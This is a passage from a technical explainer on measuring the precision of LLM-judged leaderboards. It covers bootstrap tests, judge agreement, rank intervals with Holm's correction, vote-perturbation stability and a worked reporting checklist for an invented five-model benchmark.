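2. For each prompt drawn, pick one of the ten stored verdicts at random for each model.
3. Calculate both models' win rates from these verdicts and note which model is ahead.
4. Repeat the first three steps 20,000 times.
5. Count how often the model with the higher published rank is ahead. If the share is below 95%, treat the two as indistinguishable.

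Using the same prompts for both models preserves the pairing. Drawing a single run matches a benchmark that judges each response once. If the published score averages ten runs, step 2 should instead draw ten runs with replacement and average them. If only one run exists, resampling the prompts is enough, because each stored verdict already includes the judge's random variation.

For models A and B above, a lead of 1.4 standard errors would keep A ahead in about 92% of the resamples, which is below the 95% threshold, so the two would count as tied. The threshold is lenient because whichever model leads is ranked first, so two equally good models would be counted as different about 10% of the time. A threshold of 97.5% lowers that to 5%, and in Ayyagari's data it changed the number of indistinguishable pairs by at most one per judge.

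### A ranking that repeats but isn't precise

Ayyagari ranked ten models with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the principal judge. On both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs, and no model's win rate against the baseline crossed 50% between runs. But the bootstrap couldn't separate six of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the ranking on Arena-Hard, or four of the nine on AlpacaEval 2.

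The two results are compatible because every run used the same prompts, so re-running the judge can't show what would happen with different prompts. To separate the causes, Ayyagari repeated the bootstrap with only the prompts varying, then with only the runs varying. Each cell gives the number of indistinguishable pairs out of nine.

| Judge | Arena-Hard: prompts / runs / both | AlpacaEval 2: prompts / runs / both |
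|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 / 3 / 6 | 4 / 2 / 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 / 3 / 7 | 2 / 0 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 / 4 / 6 | 4 / 2 / 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 / 4 / 7 | not completed |

The judge's variation alone leaves up to four pairs of models unresolved, but nearly all of them are close pairs that the choice of prompts leaves unresolved anyway. Even a perfectly repeatable judge would have left five to seven Arena-Hard pairs unresolved. These counts depend on which ten models are compared, and a group with wider gaps would have fewer unresolved pairs.

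The noisier judges' top groups changed between runs. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in 51% to 62% of run pairs, depending on how exact ties are broken. Sonnet 4.6's top three stayed the same, but its top five differed in 53% of pairs. All four judges had the same leader in each of their runs.

Haiku's top five differed in 36% to 56% of run pairs, although the judge flipped only 0.13% of its verdicts. Two models were almost level for fifth place and tied exactly in three of the ten runs, so a few flips were enough to swap them. A change in the top five therefore reflects the gap between fifth and sixth place as much as the judge's inconsistency.

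### How a second judge changes the order

Ayyagari also compared the rankings from different judges. With ten models there are 45 pairs, and the third column is calculated from tau.

| Judges | Tau, Arena-Hard | Pairs in opposite order | Tau, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 8 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 13 | – |
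| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 10 | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 5 | – |

Rankings from two runs of the same judge had an average tau of 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.92 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.96 for Gemini. Moving from one Sonnet version to the next therefore changed the ranking more than re-running either version, and switching to a judge from another developer could change it much more. With only ten models, the lowest tau, 0.42, isn't statistically distinguishable from no agreement.

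On Arena-Hard, a length limit of 2,048 tokens cut off about 13% of the models' answers, and judges may differ in how severely they treat an unfinished answer. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 agree much more closely on AlpacaEval 2, where the limit had little effect. Unfinished answers may therefore explain part of the disagreement on Arena-Hard, but the two benchmarks also have different prompts. Ayyagari hasn't yet repeated the test with complete answers.

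A further test used 15 orderings that one might expect in advance, such as a developer's larger model ranking above its smaller one. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs. Only eight held in every run of every judge that assessed them, while ten held in a majority of each judge's runs.

Some of the failures reflect wrong expectations more than bad judging. For example, all three judges with AlpacaEval 2 results ranked Qwen3-Next-80B above the larger Qwen3-235B, even after a correction for length. The disagreement over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard is more worrying. Gemini ranked itself higher in every run, while the three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher in every run. Self-preference would explain this, but the unfinished answers might too.

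The eight surviving orderings may not be precise either. They held for several judges but on one fixed set of prompts, and a different set could reverse a small lead.

### Rank intervals

A model's rank interval is the range of ranks that the data can't rule out. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, compute it from paired tests between that model and each of the others. The best rank in the interval is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

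Because each model takes part in many tests, some would come out significant by chance. The researchers use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with a strict threshold and each larger p-value with a looser one, and stops at the first test that isn't significant. If Model C is one of five models, it takes part in four tests. A 95% interval allows an error rate of 2.5% on each side, so the thresholds for those tests are 0.025/4, 0.025/3, 0.025/2 and 0.025.

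| Other model | p-value for "better than C" | p-value for "worse than C" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.988 |
| D | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| E | 0.998 | 0.002 |

A is significantly better than C, because its p-value of 0.001 is below the threshold of 0.00625. B is not, because its p-value of 0.012 is above 0.0083, and the procedure stops there. Only E is significantly worse than C. C's rank interval therefore runs from 2 to 4. Without the correction, B would also have counted as better, and the interval would have been 3 to 4.

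A simpler method takes the range of ranks that a model occupies across bootstrap resamples, but this range can be too narrow when models are equally good. In simulations, such intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties and only 66% with ties. The corrected tests reached at least 98% in both cases. If five models are equal, each could hold any of the five places, so a correct interval has to include all five. A bootstrap starts from the observed order, so a model that came first by luck will seldom fall to fifth.

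Neuhof and Benjamini applied the corrected tests to 45 models in a public set of human votes from Chatbot Arena. They used Bradley–Terry strengths and included only models with more than 2,000 comparisons.

| Model | Published rank | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 |
| o3 | 2 | 2–7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 4–8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 9–20 |
| Grok 3 Mini (high) | 24 | 17–29 |

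The same calculation works for an LLM judge's verdicts. The 95% guarantee applies to each model separately, so we could expect up to two of the 45 intervals to miss the true value. The guarantee also doesn't hold if a reader picks out the most impressive model first and then quotes its interval.

These intervals describe a model's rank on one kind of task. For a new task, Neuhof and Benjamini build a prediction interval from the rank intervals on many existing tasks. More prompts narrow a rank interval but may not narrow a prediction interval, because a model's true rank can differ between tasks. The method needs many tasks for a strong guarantee. With eight, such as the categories of MT-Bench, 95% intervals for each task would support a coverage guarantee of at most about 73%.

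*MÖVE* takes the simpler approach of reporting tiers. It resampled the items within each dataset to calculate a confidence interval for each of 39 models, then checked whether the intervals of adjacent models in the ranking overlapped. On question answering, only two of the 38 adjacent pairs were distinguishable, and 16 models shared the top tier. On summarisation, seven pairs were distinguishable, and the top tier contained only one model.

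Re-running the judge alone gave intervals for mean scores that were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, while neighbours in the question-answering ranking are 0.006 apart on average. Checking for overlap is too strict, though, because without pairing, two intervals of equal width separate only when the gap between the means is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. Paired tests, which reduce that error, would probably have split some of these tiers.

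### How few comparisons can decide a rank

Another way to judge a lead is to count how many verdicts would have to change to erase it. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) estimated how much each comparison affects the gap between two models' Bradley–Terry strengths, then changed the most influential comparisons and refitted the strengths. Among 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, reversing three or deleting five was enough to change the top model. Changing the top model on MT-Bench took more reversals, 46 among 3,355 human verdicts.

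The search picked the three votes, out of 57,477, that would affect the ranking most. Reversing 30 votes at random barely changed it. Three were enough mainly because the top two models were almost level. A stricter test required the lower model's confidence interval to end up entirely above the other's, which took 13 times as many changes on average. The smaller number is still the relevant one for manipulation, because an attacker can choose which votes to influence.

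Removing a model can alter the ranking more than changing a few votes does. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places.

In a benchmark with a fixed baseline, all verdicts count equally, so finding how many must change to reverse a ranking takes no search. A one-percentage-point lead over 500 prompts is five wins, so turning six of the leader's wins into losses reverses the order. If the judge has a flip rate of 5%, random variation alone typically shifts a model's total by about five wins between two runs.

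### A reporting checklist, filled in

The checklist below combines the tests from the earlier sections. Its entries describe an invented benchmark with five models called Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Fir.

| What to report | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Judge and settings | Exact version, dates of the runs, temperature 0, reasoning allowance of 4,000 tokens, caching off |
| Judge's instructions | Full text published. Two other wordings gave the same order, except that one swapped Birch and Cedar |
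| Prompts and responses | 500 prompts and one stored response per model. No response reached the length limit |
| Flip rate | 4% over five runs on 100 prompts (8% of verdicts wavered, with an average flip rate of 50%) |
| Ties in comparisons | 22%: the winner changed with the order in 16% of pairs, and the judge declared a tie in 6% |
| Score histogram and tie rate | In a separate scoring from 1 to 10: 46% eights, 30% sevens, 15% nines, 7% sixes, 2% fives. Tie probability 33%, so the ranking uses comparisons |
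| Cycles | 1.5% of triples, against 12% for random verdicts with the same share of ties. Tie contradictions 9%, against 31% |
| Design | Round robin in both orders, ranked by average win rate |
| Second judge | From another developer. It ordered one of ten pairs of models differently (tau 0.80) |
| Precision | 95% rank intervals from paired tests with Holm's correction. The standard error of a difference is 1.8 points |

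Ayyagari also recommends publishing every verdict from every run, so that readers can calculate their own intervals. The invented benchmark re-runs only 100 prompts, fewer than Ayyagari's proposal of at least five full runs, because the variance formula favours spending the rest of the budget on new prompts. Its results are as follows:

| Model | Win rate, main judge | Rank interval | Win rate, second judge | Rank interval |
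|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 68% | 1 | 63% | 1 |
| Birch | 57% | 2–3 | 52% | 3 |
| Cedar | 55% | 2–3 | 58% | 2 |
| Elm | 41% | 4 | 46% | 4 |
| Fir | 29% | 5 | 31% | 5 |

The report supports the claim that both judges rank Ash first among these five models on prompts of this kind. It also supports placing Elm fourth and Fir fifth, since both judges agree on those places and every lead over Elm or Fir is more than three standard errors.

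The results don't support calling Birch the second-best model. The main judge puts Birch two points ahead of Cedar, a lead of only 1.1 standard errors, and the second judge puts Cedar six points ahead. Running the main judge more times wouldn't settle the question. Adding prompts might show which model that judge scores higher, but the judges could still disagree. The builder should list the two as sharing second place or have people compare a sample of their answers.

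The size of Ash's lead over Cedar is uncertain too, because it is 13 points with the main judge and five with the second. Ash's 68% also depends on the other four models, so it can't show that Ash's answers are good enough for a particular use.

The report also does not show that Ash is the best at programming. If 80 of the 500 prompts concern programming and results on them vary as much as on the rest, the standard error of a difference on them is about 4.5 points, and the builder would need to publish separate rank intervals for programming. If an earlier edition gave Birch 52%, the rise to 57% would not be evidence of improvement unless the judge version, instructions, prompts and the four competing models had all stayed the same.
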